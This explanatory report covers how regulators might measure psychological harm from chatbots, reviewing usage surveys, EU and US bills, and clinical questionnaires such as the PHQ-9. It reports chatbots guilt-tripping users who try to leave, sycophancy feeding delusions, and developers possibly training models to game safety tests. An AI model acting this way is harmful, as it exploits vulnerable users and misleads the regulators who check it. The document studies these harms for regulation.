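# Measuring psychological harm from conversational AI for use in regulation

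## What is being measured, and what makes a measure usable by a regulator

Conversational AI is software, usually built on a large language model, that holds open-ended conversations with people. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are marketed mainly as general assistants, while companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI are marketed for friendship, romance or emotional support. People confide in both kinds of product, and some have come to serious harm. Legislators have responded with bills and laws that require providers to assess the psychological risks of their products, sometimes before release. These assessments need a measure, which is a procedure for rating a chatbot's effects on its users as a number or grade that an official can compare with a limit.

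### Who turns to chatbots for support

Estimates of how many people use chatbots for emotional or personal purposes depend a good deal on the question asked. Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that 10% of US adults ever use chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Among adults under 30, one in five get emotional support from chatbots, according to Pew's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). The health research organisation KFF asked about mental health information or advice and found that 16% of adults had sought it from AI in the past year. Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center (2026) counted any use for social, emotional or personal purposes, which covered 27% of adult internet users.

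Estimates of how many people use AI for emotional support depend as much on the frequency of use counted as on the wording of the question. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, surveyed 2,028 British adults and found that 33% had turned to AI for company, social contact or emotional support in the previous year, but only 8% did so weekly and 4% daily. Among that 33%, 68% used general-purpose AI and 5% used a companion product, so a test that covered only companion apps would miss most of the use.

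Young people use chatbots for emotional support more than adults do, and often in private. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that 19.2% of Americans aged 12 to 21, about 8.2 million people, had asked a chatbot for help when sad, angry, nervous or stressed, up from 13.1% a year earlier. Of these, 63% had told nobody, so parents and doctors can give only an incomplete account of any harm.

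### The harms at issue

Emotional dependence is reliance on a chatbot for comfort or connection that the user struggles to control, or that crowds out other parts of life. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a picture of it: when Character.AI went down, negative posts in a forum of its users spiked, and some people described symptoms of withdrawal. Researchers draw the line between use and dependence in different places. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, treat reliance as harmless in itself and speak of overreliance only when it becomes increasingly intense, compulsive, exclusive or damaging to the user's autonomy. They count harm separately again. In 114 conversations that adult users of Character.AI and Replika had donated, they found at least one behaviour linked to overreliance in 63.2%, and observable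 harm in 10.5%. An official who took the behaviour for the harm would report a figure six times too high. (The lower figure has its own weakness, since a transcript shows only the harm that comes up in the conversation.)

Distress covers depression, anxiety and loneliness. Clinicians have measured all three for decades, but it is hard to tell how much of a user's distress comes from the chatbot and how much the user already had.

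Manipulation means steering people against their own interests by pressure or deceit. The psychiatrist Marlynn Wei, in testimony to a US House subcommittee in November 2025 (*Testimony of Marlynn Wei, M.D., J.D.*), cites research in which five of six companion apps used emotional tactics such as guilt ("You're leaving me already?") on users who tried to leave. *AI Chatbots* (2026), by Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS), which advises the state legislature, gives unwanted purchases and the surrender of private information as further examples. A manipulated user may feel no distress, so a mood questionnaire can miss this harm entirely.

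Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, which is known as sycophancy. Agreement can strengthen the delusion of a user who has begun to believe that he has found a secret truth or that the chatbot is a god. Journalists call the result "AI psychosis". As Wei points out, that is not a clinical term, and nobody yet knows whether chatbots cause such episodes or contribute to them in people already at risk.

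The last harm is failure in a suicidal crisis, which can happen in a single reply. A model fails when it does not detect signs that a user is in danger, gives information that makes the danger worse, or never directs the user to help.

### From design to harm

These harms occur at different points in one causal chain. Suppose a company tunes its model to keep people talking. Users who say goodnight then get messages pleading with them to stay. One user feels wanted, stays up late and is sad when the conversation ends. Six months later, she sees her friends less and has become depressed. Each kind of measure gives information about some of these steps and little or none about the rest.

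| Link in the chain | Example | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Product design | Training that favours long conversations | Inspection of the product and the company's documents |
| Model behaviour | Pleading when the user says goodnight | Tests with simulated users; conversation logs |
| Short-term state | Comfort, then sadness at parting | Questionnaires during a trial; measures of manipulation |
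| Lasting harm | Lost friendships, depression, self-harm | Clinical questionnaires repeated over months; reports of harm |

A result at one link supports a claim about another only if somebody has shown that the two are connected. In medicine, an early result that stands in for the one that matters is called a surrogate endpoint. Doctors accept blood pressure as a surrogate for stroke because long studies tied the two together. That work has barely begun for chatbots. JCOTS finds little evidence of population-wide causal connections between design features and emotional harm, but a growing body of correlations.

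The trial by Kirk and colleagues shows that different measures of a chatbot's effects can disagree. They built five versions of one model, ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking, and had 2,028 adults each talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Compared with the cold versions, the warm ones left people in a slightly better mood after a conversation but raised sadness at parting by about 6 points on a 100-point scale. The difference in emotional health at the end of the month, a score that combined depression, anxiety and general wellbeing, was zero. Depending on which of these a regulator measured, it would have found a benefit, a warning sign or no effect. Attachment peaked with the moderately warm version and was lower with the warmest.

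The same behaviour can also affect people differently. *From Lived Experience to Insight* (Chandra, Naik and colleagues, 2024) draws on a survey of 283 people who had experience of mental illness and had been hurt in some way by a chatbot. It uses their accounts to identify 19 harmful AI behaviours, 21 psychological impacts and 15 personal contexts that shape how the behaviours lead to the impacts. The effects lasted a few days in about a third of the incidents, and up to a year or more in 7.6%. Because the survey included only people who had been harmed, these figures don't show how common harm is among chatbot users in general.

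### Some ideas from measurement

Reliability is the degree to which a measure gives the same result when nothing has changed. A bathroom scale that shows 70 kg, then 74, then 68 within a minute is unreliable. Validity is the degree to which a measure measures what it is supposed to. A scale that always shows 75 kg for a person who weighs 70 kg is reliable but not valid.

The same split appears in automated tests. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) describes a test in which a language model judge scores a chatbot's conversations with simulated users. Scores from two different judges correlated at 0.91, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. When 27 clinicians rated single replies, their ratings correlated with the judge's at 0.49. These figures are not fully comparable, because single replies are harder to score than whole conversations and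 clinicians also disagree with one another. A psychiatrist who scored whole conversations agreed more closely with the judge, at 0.73. But two language models may make the same mistakes, so their agreement does not establish that either is right.

Validity has several parts. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) distinguishes content validity (whether a test covers all of what it is meant to measure or only the easy part) from criterion validity (whether its scores agree with outside evidence, including later real-world outcomes). A dependence questionnaire built around hours of use would have poor content validity, because a student may spend five hours a day with a chatbot on coursework and not miss it at weekends. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that young adults' own accounts of their dependence did not match some existing measures, especially those that rely on time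 spent.

A measure has measurement invariance if the same score means the same thing in different groups. *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions* (Gault, 2026) reports on a Gallup survey of more than 16,000 people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries. Almost half of the Australians with AI friends rated the relationship as high in quality, compared with 12% of those in Poland. Australians may have better AI friendships, or Poles may be slower to give anything a high rating. The two figures are not comparable until someone checks for invariance. The same problem arises when a regulator applies a scale developed with adults to 14-year-olds.

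Sensitivity and specificity describe how well a test sorts people, or products, into cases and non-cases. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the test flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. If 20 of 1,000 users are dependent, a test with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity will flag 18 of them, along with 98 of the other 980 users. Fewer than one in six of the 116 people flagged are dependent, because dependence is rare in this group. The share of the tested group that has a condition is called the base rate, which is 2% here.

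Researchers often state the size of an effect in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much scores ordinarily vary between people. On a wellbeing scale with an SD of 10 points, an effect of 0.5 SD is 5 points. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people who discussed emotional matters with the AI for a month ended with emotional health 0.06 SD lower than people who discussed politics. A drop of that size would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 48th, which few would notice. But a small average change can hide large changes in a few people. If one user in a hundred fell by 1 SD and the other 99 did not change, the average would fall by 0.01 SD, too little for a trial of this size to detect.

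Studies also differ in how well they can show cause. In an observational study, researchers record what people do of their own accord. In the Gallup survey, for example, young people who used AI as a friend reported more loneliness, but Gallup's researchers said they could not tell whether loneliness had led them to AI, AI had affected their social lives, or something else explained both. In a randomised trial, researchers assign treatments by chance, which makes the groups alike on average at the start, so a later difference most likely comes from the treatment. The paper by Kirk and colleagues includes both kinds of comparison. The researchers randomly assigned people to a warm or a cold model, but did not randomly assign them to the month-long study or the separate single-conversation study, so they do not interpret differences between the two studies as cause and effect.

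### What a regulator needs from a measure

A measure good enough for a journal can still be useless to a regulator, who has to apply it on a deadline to a company with a financial stake in the result. Six conditions affect whether a regulator can use a measure.

The measure has to be usable before release, when the product has no public users, no logs and no record of complaints. A measure that needs a year of follow-up can only be used for monitoring after release.

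Others must be able to repeat the measurement. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 AI safety benchmarks and notes that scores often shift with the wording of a prompt, the random seed or the version of the automated judge. It recommends recording all of these exactly, along with the model version and the date. A company's own laboratory and an outside one should then get nearly the same score.

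A usable measure has to separate safer products from less safe ones. If the same chatbot fails 12% of scenarios one day and 15% the next, a 3-point gap between two chatbots doesn't show that one is safer. It should also be clear whether a score reflects only how the product behaves or also how many people use it. In a trial benchmark on teenagers' mental health, Yu and colleagues found that a model from OpenAI and one from Anthropic each gave inadequate replies in 12.5% of scenarios about suicide attempts. Yet they estimated that the total burden of potential harm was about 14 times as great for the OpenAI model, mostly because far more teenagers use ChatGPT.

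The score must predict real harm. Yu and colleagues warn that halving a toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm to users. They also found that 68% of the tests they reviewed rely on single-turn exchanges, but psychological harm often builds up over many turns, a problem that *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) also raises. This requirement is hard to meet when testing before release, because lasting harm takes months to appear. A long study could show that an early score predicts later harm, and regulators could then use the early score alone. But JCOTS observes that a chatbot can change a great deal in two years under the same name, so the prediction may need to be checked again.

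Companies will also train their models to pass any test that decides whether they can sell them, so the test must be hard to game. If it counts pleas such as "please don't leave", a developer can remove those words and keep users talking by other means. If the test questions are public, they may end up in the model's training data, and a good score then shows little more than that the model was trained on them.

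The measure must also survive a challenge in court. A provider whose launch is blocked by a failed test will hire experts to attack the test. US federal judges deciding whether to admit expert evidence consider whether anyone has tested the method, its error rate and whether other specialists accept it. An agency also has to explain how its evidence supports its decision, so a cut-off that an official chose because it looked about right would be hard to defend.

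## What laws and bills ask companies to measure

Most of the legal texts that would require companies to assess the psychological effects of chatbots are still proposals. Writing for the European Parliament's research service in May, Negreiro and Anaç (2026) noted that very few countries had put forward legislation on AI companions and that the European Union had no legal framework specific to them. China has drawn up rules for human-like AI services, and California passed a law on companion chatbots in autumn 2025. The European Commission followed with a proposal in September 2026, and several American drafts exist. These texts use phrases such as "emotional dependence" and "significant harm", and anyone complying with or enforcing the texts must first define those phrases in observable terms.

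### The EU KIDS Act

The European Commission's *Proposal for EU KIDS Act*, published on 17 September 2026, would limit the social media accounts of children under 15 and also covers chatbots. According to *European Digital Compliance* (2026), a quarterly survey by the law firm Morrison Foerster, the public could comment on the proposal until 3 December 2026, and adoption is unlikely before 2028. The Commission has also postponed most national laws on the same subject for 12 months, with exceptions for France and Greece.

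Article 14 applies to AI companions and general conversational chatbots that minors can use. Their providers would have to avoid features and behaviours that simulate personal relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies" (Roeingh, 2026, *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*). To prove a breach, an official would therefore have to show that the product simulates a relationship and that the simulation is likely to make children dependent.

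Testers can look for simulated relationships in transcripts, but a list of forbidden phrases would not catch them all, because a chatbot can feel like a friend without calling itself one. Roeingh points out that consistently empathic, agreeable and human-like replies can have this effect.

Likely dependency is harder to measure because it is a prediction about users. Suppose a feature makes 3 in every 100 children dependent. If a million children use it, it will almost certainly make some of them dependent (about 30,000), but any particular child is unlikely to become dependent. Whether the feature breaks the rule depends on whether "likely" refers to the whole group or to each child, and a company cannot choose a cut-off until it knows which.

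The Commission's rules for social media are easier to check. According to *Where Does the KIDS Act Fit in the EU's Digital Rulebook?* (Galissaire, 2026), Article 9 of the proposal also bans designs likely to encourage compulsive or excessive use, but it names some of them: autoplay, endless feeds without meaningful breaks, notifications that pull minors back, and schemes in which users lose benefits if they stay away. An inspector can see whether an app has autoplay without measuring anyone's state of mind. *From Buzzword to Legal Category* (Fernandes and Palumbo, 2026) observes that the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed soon afterwards, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their operative provisions.

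Roeingh argues that the line between attachment and dependency is unclear. A child may return to the same companion, confide in it and find comfort there without obvious harm. Roeingh says the grey area begins when regular use turns into reliance, for example when the chatbot acts upset as the child leaves, presents itself as irreplaceable or draws the child away from other people. These examples mostly describe the chatbot's behaviour, so a provider that searched transcripts for them would be measuring something different from one that gave children a questionnaire about their reliance on the product. The two providers could reach opposite conclusions about the same chatbot.

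Even the rule's purpose can be read in more than one way. Euractiv's *L'EU Kids Act vise les chatbots IA trop amicaux* quotes Commissioner Henna Virkkunen as saying that chatbots could no longer play the part of "human friends" to minors. On that view, a tester would mainly need to check whether a chatbot poses as a friend. Roeingh reads Article 14 as targeting the design choices that turn companionship into dependency, rather than companionship itself. Testers would then need some way to measure dependency.

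Providers would have to assess the risks before deployment and keep monitoring them afterwards. Morrison Foerster also lists mandatory child-safety testing among the duties. In Roeingh's example of what such testing would have to catch, a companion chatbot remembers that a child was lonely yesterday, says it missed them and promises always to be there. None of these messages looks harmful alone, but over weeks or months they may lead the child to rely on the chatbot more and on other people less. A test that scored replies one at a time would pass all of them. The monitoring duty could catch some of what testing misses, but micro and small enterprises are exempt from it, and a company with few employees can still have many young users.

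Article 14 would also, by default, bar a chatbot from using information from a minor's earlier conversations in later ones, except where safety requires it. Roeingh traces this rule to the reasoning in Recital 32 of the proposal that lasting memory lets a system accumulate sensitive information and reinforce harmful patterns over time.

Most of this rule can be tested without a psychological measure. A tester can tell the chatbot that their dog has died, open a new conversation the next day and see whether the chatbot mentions it. Because of the safety exception, the tester must also check that the chatbot remembers disclosures such as a child's suicidal thoughts, since forgetting them would leave it without vital context in the next conversation. It is unclear whether a remark such as "nobody at school talks to me" falls under the exception. The Commission wants to restrict memory so that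 fewer children become dependent, but a pass would show only that the memory feature is off, not that dependence has fallen.

Galissaire writes that the KIDS Act's duties would apply unless the provider has established that the user is over 18, and that the authorities that supervise the EU's AI Act would enforce them for chatbots. LaCasse's *European Commission unveils EU KIDS Act* describes independent audits of new products and services and fines of up to 6% of global annual revenue, and it presents the duties as falling on very large platforms. But an exemption from monitoring for micro and small enterprises would be pointless if the other duties in Article 14 did not apply to them, so Roeingh's broader account is more plausible on that point. It is less certain whether the audits would extend to a small companion app.

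Commission President Ursula von der Leyen said that the act is "reversing the burden of proof", since platforms must show that they are safe by design. Without an accepted measure, both companies and authorities would struggle to prove whether a chatbot creates dependency, so whichever side carries the burden of proof would lose. The Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Proposed EU KIDS Act* (2026) welcomes the inclusion of both companions and general chatbots, but asks for clearly defined and independently verified protections.

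### Manipulation under the EU AI Act

The AI Act already prohibits some manipulation. Article 5 bans "purposefully manipulative techniques that could materially distort behavior and cause significant harm", according to a summary by Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament who helped steer the Act through, quoted in Tech Policy Press' *EU's Role in Teen AI Safety*. Many chatbots otherwise have only basic transparency duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine.

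According to Benifei's summary, if a companion app makes users feel guilty when they say goodbye, an authority would first need to show that the technique is purposeful. Internal documents might show this if the company chose the messages because they kept people talking, but training can also produce such messages without anyone asking for them. A trial could then show whether the messages change behaviour, for instance by keeping people online for another 20 minutes. The last and hardest step is to show significant harm. An extra 20 minutes online is not a significant harm to most people. Months of lost sleep might be, but a short trial would not reveal that.

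*Risks and Rights in Artificial Companionship* (2026), which a Sciences Po law clinic produced with the European consumer organisation BEUC, reviewed EU law and tried out Replika, Character.AI and Snapchat's My AI. It concluded that Article 5 is of limited use against companion apps, partly because it is unclear which of their practices count as manipulative. The KIDS Act would intervene earlier than Article 5, because a likely dependency would be enough, without proof of resulting harm. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which is meant for developers of the underlying models, also covers harmful manipulation. Researchers usually test for this by checking whether a model can change people's beliefs or choices.

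### The SAFE KIDS Act

The *SAFE KIDS Act*, a bill that Senators Curtis and Schiff introduced in the U.S. Senate in 2026, is more explicit about what a company must assess. The company has to estimate how likely "covered harm" is, which includes severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological harm to a child, such as a depressive, anxiety or eating disorder. Clinicians have established ways to diagnose these conditions, but the bill counts only harm that the chatbot has "proximately caused", meaning, roughly, that the link is close enough for the law to hold the provider responsible.

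Measuring a chatbot's effect on mental illness directly can require a very large trial. Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 teenagers would develop a depressive disorder in a given year anyway, and that a chatbot raises the number to 103. Across a million teenage users, that means 3,000 additional cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual level of statistical significance, a randomised trial would need roughly 160,000 teenagers in each of two groups. No company will run such a trial before each release, so companies would have to rely on earlier signs that are easier to measure.

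The bill requires an assessment before children first get access, before any update with a materially different feature or version, and once a year after launch. The company would have to consider differences between age groups, known vulnerabilities of children, academic research and "empirical data from actual use". At the first assessment, the company will have no data from children's use of the product unless it has run a trial. It could use data from adults or from an older product only if children respond to the new product in a similar way, which the assessment is partly meant to establish.

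A separate provision on emotional dependence covers the chatbot's output rather than the child's health. It prohibits providers from knowingly or recklessly offering children a chatbot that produces output "designed to promote" isolation from family or friends, or primary reliance on the chatbot for emotional support. This test is based on purpose, while the KIDS Act's is based on likely effects. If thousands of children came to rely on a warm, patient chatbot that nobody had designed for that purpose, it could breach the European rule but comply with the American one. A chatbot that clumsily pleaded with children to stay, but had no effect on them, might comply with the European rule and breach the American one.

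The bill lists these outputs as examples of what would lead a child to believe they are talking to a human. A provider might therefore argue that the ban does not cover a chatbot that urges a child to drop their friends but keeps reminding the child that it is software. A court might well reject this argument, but an auditor would need to know whether the ban applies before writing a test.

Every provider would also undergo an annual independent audit. Auditors would test the chatbot's outputs through controlled accounts, without using any child's real conversations, and would try to provoke failures. They would also judge whether the safeguards work, using aggregated evidence that identifies nobody. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, would set the principles for these audits. The bill sets no score that a chatbot must reach. It requires measures that "reasonably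 mitigate" the risks, and auditors would examine whether those measures are proportionate. It also gives no method for estimating the probability of a depressive disorder from a chatbot's replies in a test account.

The independence rules could also affect the results. An auditor must not have received money from any chatbot provider in the past three years, but the provider pays for the audit. Read literally, the rule would bar a firm that was paid for this year's audit from carrying out next year's. A different auditor would then have to test the product each year, and any change in its score could come from the change of auditor. A precise protocol would reduce this problem, and the U.S. Senate bill would at least let approved researchers examine audit methods with identifying details removed.

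### A model bill for testing before release

The Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act* is a template for state legislatures and has no force until a state adopts it. It goes further than the Senate bill by requiring chatbots that minors might use to pass a state-overseen evaluation before release, a form of advance approval that is controversial. The evaluation must cover a list of mental-health harms that includes "emotional dependency", suicidal ideation, eating disorders, substance use and grooming.

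The template does not define emotional dependency, but it uses the term in its definition of grooming, which it describes as a pattern of escalating intimacy that isolates a minor or wears down their boundaries, "resulting in emotional dependency". In the prescribed tests, evaluators talk to the chatbot as simulated minors of different ages. They can observe escalating intimacy this way, but not the resulting dependency, because a simulated child cannot withdraw from friends or lose sleep wanting to talk to the chatbot. The evaluators would have to infer that a real child would have become dependent.

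The template is otherwise the most specific of these texts on method. The evaluation must include longer, multi-turn conversations and attempts to get around the chatbot's protections, and the evaluator must run these tests separately from the company's own. A state agency would assign the evaluator from a list of at least five and pay them from a dedicated fund, so that no company chooses or directly pays its evaluator. An evaluator could serve the same company for at most two cycles in a row.

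The bill would leave the pass mark to the state agency, which would have 180 days from the law's effective date to publish standards. Chatbots already on the market would have to undergo an evaluation within three months of that date, so the first evaluations could fall due before the agency has set the pass mark.

The template would require a new evaluation after any substantive change, including changes to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), safety filters or content policies. Companies make such changes often, so a measure that requires following real users for six months would be too slow. Evaluators would need tests they can finish in days or weeks. The template also prohibits developers from optimising a chatbot for minors to maximise agreeability, engagement or session length, which an inspector could check from training records and company documents.

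### Suicidal ideation and the American agencies

California's SB 243 imposes a reporting duty and refers to methods for measuring suicidal ideation (thoughts of suicide). The Future of Life Institute's template would similarly require operators to detect signs of suicidal ideation with "evidence-based methods" and publish each year how often they activated their crisis procedures.

Such counts are hard to interpret. If a company reports 4,000 activations one year and 8,000 the next, its users may be in greater distress, it may have twice as many users, or its detector may have improved. A company whose detector misses most people in danger would report a low number, which could be mistaken for a sign of safety. To compare two companies, an official would need to know how many people use each product and what share of crises each detector catches.

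*Bans on AI Companions Hurt the Kids They Aim to Protect* (2025), from the technology policy think tank ITIF, objects that bans aimed at companions often also cover general chatbots and would keep young people from legitimate uses. This objection has less force against a duty to measure, since general-purpose products accounted for most of the emotional use that Kirk and colleagues found.

The FTC opened an inquiry into companion chatbots in 2025, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, held an advisory meeting on generative AI for mental health that November. Neither step creates a standard that products must meet. The SAFE KIDS Act, however, would have the FTC write the rules for audits. It would also allow a chatbot to attempt to diagnose or treat a child only if the chatbot was designed for that purpose and the FDA regulated it as a medical device.

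### The wording compared

| Text and status | Legal phrase or rule | What someone would have to measure | Method or threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU KIDS Act, Article 14 (proposal) | "likely to create emotional dependencies" | Simulated relationships, and how probable it is that minors become dependent | Assessment before release and monitoring after; Roeingh finds the boundary of dependency unclear |
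| EU KIDS Act, memory rule (proposal) | No reuse of a minor's past conversations by default, except for safety | Whether information carries over into a new conversation | A yes-or-no check, apart from the safety exception |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 (law) | Manipulation that could "cause significant harm", in Benifei's summary | Purpose, change in behaviour, and severity of harm | Harm must be significant; BEUC finds the banned practices uncertain |
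| SAFE KIDS Act, covered harm (bill) | "Severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm" | Probability of disorders that the chatbot causes | No numerical threshold; the FTC would set audit principles |
| SAFE KIDS Act, dependence (bill) | Output "designed to promote" isolation or primary reliance | Content of replies, and the purpose behind them | Controlled test accounts; no permitted failure rate |
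| Safe AI for Kids Act (template) | "emotional dependency" | Chatbot behaviour from which an evaluator infers dependency | Long conversations with simulated minors; a state agency would set the pass mark |

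## Clinical questionnaires for depression, anxiety, loneliness and suicide risk

The SAFE KIDS Act names depressive and anxiety disorders among the harms that a company must assess, and clinicians already have short questionnaires for both. Chatbot researchers often use these instead of writing their own, along with scales of loneliness, wellbeing, social contact and suicidal thoughts. Most take a few minutes, and results from many thousands of patients are available for comparison. Their developers designed them to identify people who were unwell or to monitor patients during treatment, whereas a regulator would use the scores to judge a product.

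| Instrument | What it covers | Period | Score | Usual cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PHQ-9 | Nine symptoms of depression | Past two weeks | 0 to 27 | 10 or more |
| GAD-7 | Seven symptoms of anxiety | Past two weeks | 0 to 21 | 10 or more |
| PHQ-4 | Two symptoms of each | Past two weeks | 0 to 12 | 3 or more on either half |
| UCLA, eight-item form | Loneliness | None stated | 8 to 32 | None agreed |
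| WHO-5 | Wellbeing | Past two weeks | 0 to 100, higher is better | 50 or below |
| Lubben, six-item form | Contact with family and friends | About a month | 0 to 30, higher means more contact | Below 12 |
| Columbia | Suicidal thoughts and behaviour | Past month and lifetime | Thoughts graded 1 to 5, other parts scored separately | Clinicians usually treat 4 or 5 as high risk |

### Depression and anxiety

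On the Patient Health Questionnaire (PHQ-9), people rate how often each symptom has bothered them, from 0 for "not at all" to 3 for "nearly every day". Clinicians call a total score of 5 to 9 mild, 10 to 14 moderate, 15 to 19 moderately severe and 20 or more severe. The Generalised Anxiety Disorder scale (GAD-7) uses the same ratings for nervousness, uncontrollable worry, worry about many things, trouble relaxing, restlessness, irritability and fear that something awful might happen.

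The PHQ-9 and GAD-7 are both fairly reliable. *Engagement Patterns and Clinical Outcomes Among Adolescents and Young Adults* (2026), a study of a peer-support platform, cites a correlation of 0.84 between the same people's PHQ-9 scores on two occasions, and 0.83 for the GAD-7.

Researchers check a questionnaire's accuracy by comparing its scores with diagnoses from a clinical interview. *Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* (Levis, Bhandari and colleagues, 2024) used 100 such comparisons with 44,503 participants. The best cut-off was 10 against semi-structured interviews, which leave room for clinical judgement, and 8 against fully structured interviews, which people without clinical training can read out. A meta-analysis cited in *Prevalence Estimation Using a Depression Screening Tool* found that, at a cut-off of 10, the PHQ-9 has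 a sensitivity and a specificity of 85% against semi-structured interviews. If 10% of a group has major depression, about 22% would therefore score 10 or more, so a company that surveys its users cannot report the share at or above the cut-off as the share who are depressed.

A company should not choose its own cut-off from a small sample. Levis and colleagues describe an earlier analysis of another questionnaire, the Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale, in which researchers drew 1,000 random samples of 100 people from one large dataset. The "best" cut-off ranged from 5 to 17 by chance alone. With 1,000 people in each sample, it still ranged from 8 to 13. Studies of depression questionnaires typically have about 200 participants, only about 20 of whom are depressed.

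*Effectiveness of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Provided Through a Web Application* cites a sensitivity of 89% and a specificity of 82% for the GAD-7 at the usual cut-off of 10. The scale was less accurate among pregnant women, for whom *Diagnostic Validity of the Generalized Anxiety Disorder* found that the best cut-off was 7, with a sensitivity of 73% and a specificity of 67%.

The PHQ-4 consists of the first two questions of the PHQ-9 and the first two of the GAD-7. Large surveys use it because it is short, and it loses little accuracy as a screen. *The reliability and diagnostic accuracy of the GAD-7 and GAD-2* (2026) studied 1,467 Latvian patients and found that the two anxiety questions detected 81% of people with generalised anxiety disorder at a specificity of 66%, compared with 80% at a specificity of 70% for all seven questions. The PHQ-4 is less useful for explaining how a chatbot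 has affected someone, because it has no questions about sleep, concentration or suicidal thoughts.

### One respondent, a month apart

Anna is an invented 24-year-old who starts using a chatbot for company. These are her PHQ-9 answers on the day she starts and a month later.

| Symptom | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Little interest or pleasure in things | 2 | 1 |
| Feeling down or hopeless | 2 | 1 |
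| Sleeping badly or too much | 1 | 3 |
| Tiredness | 2 | 2 |
| Poor appetite or overeating | 1 | 1 |
| Feeling like a failure | 2 | 0 |
| Trouble concentrating | 1 | 1 |
| Moving slowly, or being restless | 0 | 0 |
| Thoughts of death or self-harm | 1 | 0 |
| **Total** | **12** | **9** |

Anna's score has fallen from moderate to mild depression, below the cut-off, so a study that counts cases would record one fewer. But she now sleeps badly nearly every night because she stays up talking to the chatbot, and readers couldn't see this in a study that published only total scores.

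### The smallest change that matters

A cut-off does not show whether a three-point drop matters to a user. If the cut-off is 10, someone whose score falls from 10 to 9 crosses it but would probably not notice the change, while someone who goes from 22 to 12 feels much better and still counts as a case. The number of users who cross the cut-off depends heavily on how many started near it.

Researchers estimate the smallest change that patients notice, called the minimal clinically important difference. They have patients fill in the questionnaire at least twice and say whether they feel better, the same or worse. Then they look for the change in score that best separates those who feel better from the rest.

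Estimates of how much change matters to patients vary with the method. *How much change is enough?* (Kounali, Button and colleagues, 2022) reports on 400 British patients interviewed four times at two-week intervals. For people with moderate symptoms, the threshold was a drop of about 2 points on the PHQ-9, and a reduction of around 20% was a useful guide. *Effective dose 50 method as the minimal clinically important difference* (Bauer-Staeb, Kounali and colleagues, 2021) used data from two trials with 1,122 patients to estimate the drop at which a patient was as likely as not to report feeling better. The average was 3.7 points on the PHQ-9 and 3.3 on the GAD-7. The PHQ-9 threshold ranged from zero for people with very mild depression to 14 points for the most severe, and was 4 points for someone who starts at 12, as Anna did. The study of the peer-support platform required a drop of 5 points,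 and England's talking-therapy services require 6.

So Anna has improved by the first of these standards but not by the others. The English figure is the highest because, unlike the others, it is how large a change must be before measurement error becomes an unlikely explanation. In one of the two trials, starting scores had an SD of 5.8. With a retest correlation of 0.84, the typical error in a single score is 5.8 × √(1 − 0.84), or about 2.3 points. The difference between two scores includes the error in each, so its typical error is 2.3 × √2, or about 3.3 points. Roughly 95% of people whose depression had not changed would get two scores within 1.96 × 3.3, or 6.4 points, of each other, and Anna's three-point change is well inside that range.

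All of these thresholds come from studies of people who had sought help for depression or were in treatment for it. Most chatbot users are not depressed, and the questionnaires work worst for people with few symptoms. Among the mildest cases that Kounali and colleagues studied, only 35% of those who said they felt better had PHQ-9 scores that fell by more than the threshold.

The thresholds also measure improvement, whereas a safety regulator needs to detect harm. Scores seem to change less when people get worse. In one of the trials that Bauer-Staeb and colleagues used, the scores of patients who said they felt slightly better at the first follow-up had fallen by 3.6 points on average, while the scores of those who felt slightly worse had risen by only 0.2. This gap had closed by the third follow-up, but a regulator that reversed the improvement threshold to detect harm could still miss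 many people who felt worse.

Measurement error matters less for averages because it mostly cancels out across a large group. If individual changes have an SD of 5 points, a trial with 1,000 people in each group can detect a difference of about half a point between their average changes. No patient would notice a half-point change, but the same average could result from one user in twelve getting worse by 6 points while the rest stayed the same. A regulator would therefore also need the share of people in each group who worsened by a given amount.

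### Loneliness, wellbeing and social contact

The UCLA Loneliness Scale has 20 items, and chatbot studies often use the eight-item form. People rate statements such as "I feel left out" from 1 (never) to 4 (often or always). In its original validation, the short form correlated at 0.91 with the full scale, according to *Psychometric evaluation of the Perceived Parental Phubbing Scale (PPPS)*. Researchers check the scores by correlating them with related problems, because loneliness is not a diagnosis and there is no clinical interview to compare them with. *Psychometric Evaluation of Three Versions of the UCLA Loneliness Scale*, a survey of 400 gay and bisexual men in Taiwan, found that loneliness correlated with depression and anxiety on the 20-item, eight-item and three-item forms.

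The World Health Organization's WHO-5 has five positive statements, about feeling cheerful, calm and active, waking up rested, and having a daily life full of interesting things. People rate each from 0 to 5, and multiplying the sum by four gives a score out of 100. Doctors also use it to screen for depression, and a 2015 systematic review by Topp and colleagues put its average sensitivity at 86% and specificity at 81% for a cut-off of 50. Because it covers good moods as well as the absence of bad ones, healthy users' scores have more room to change than on the PHQ-9.

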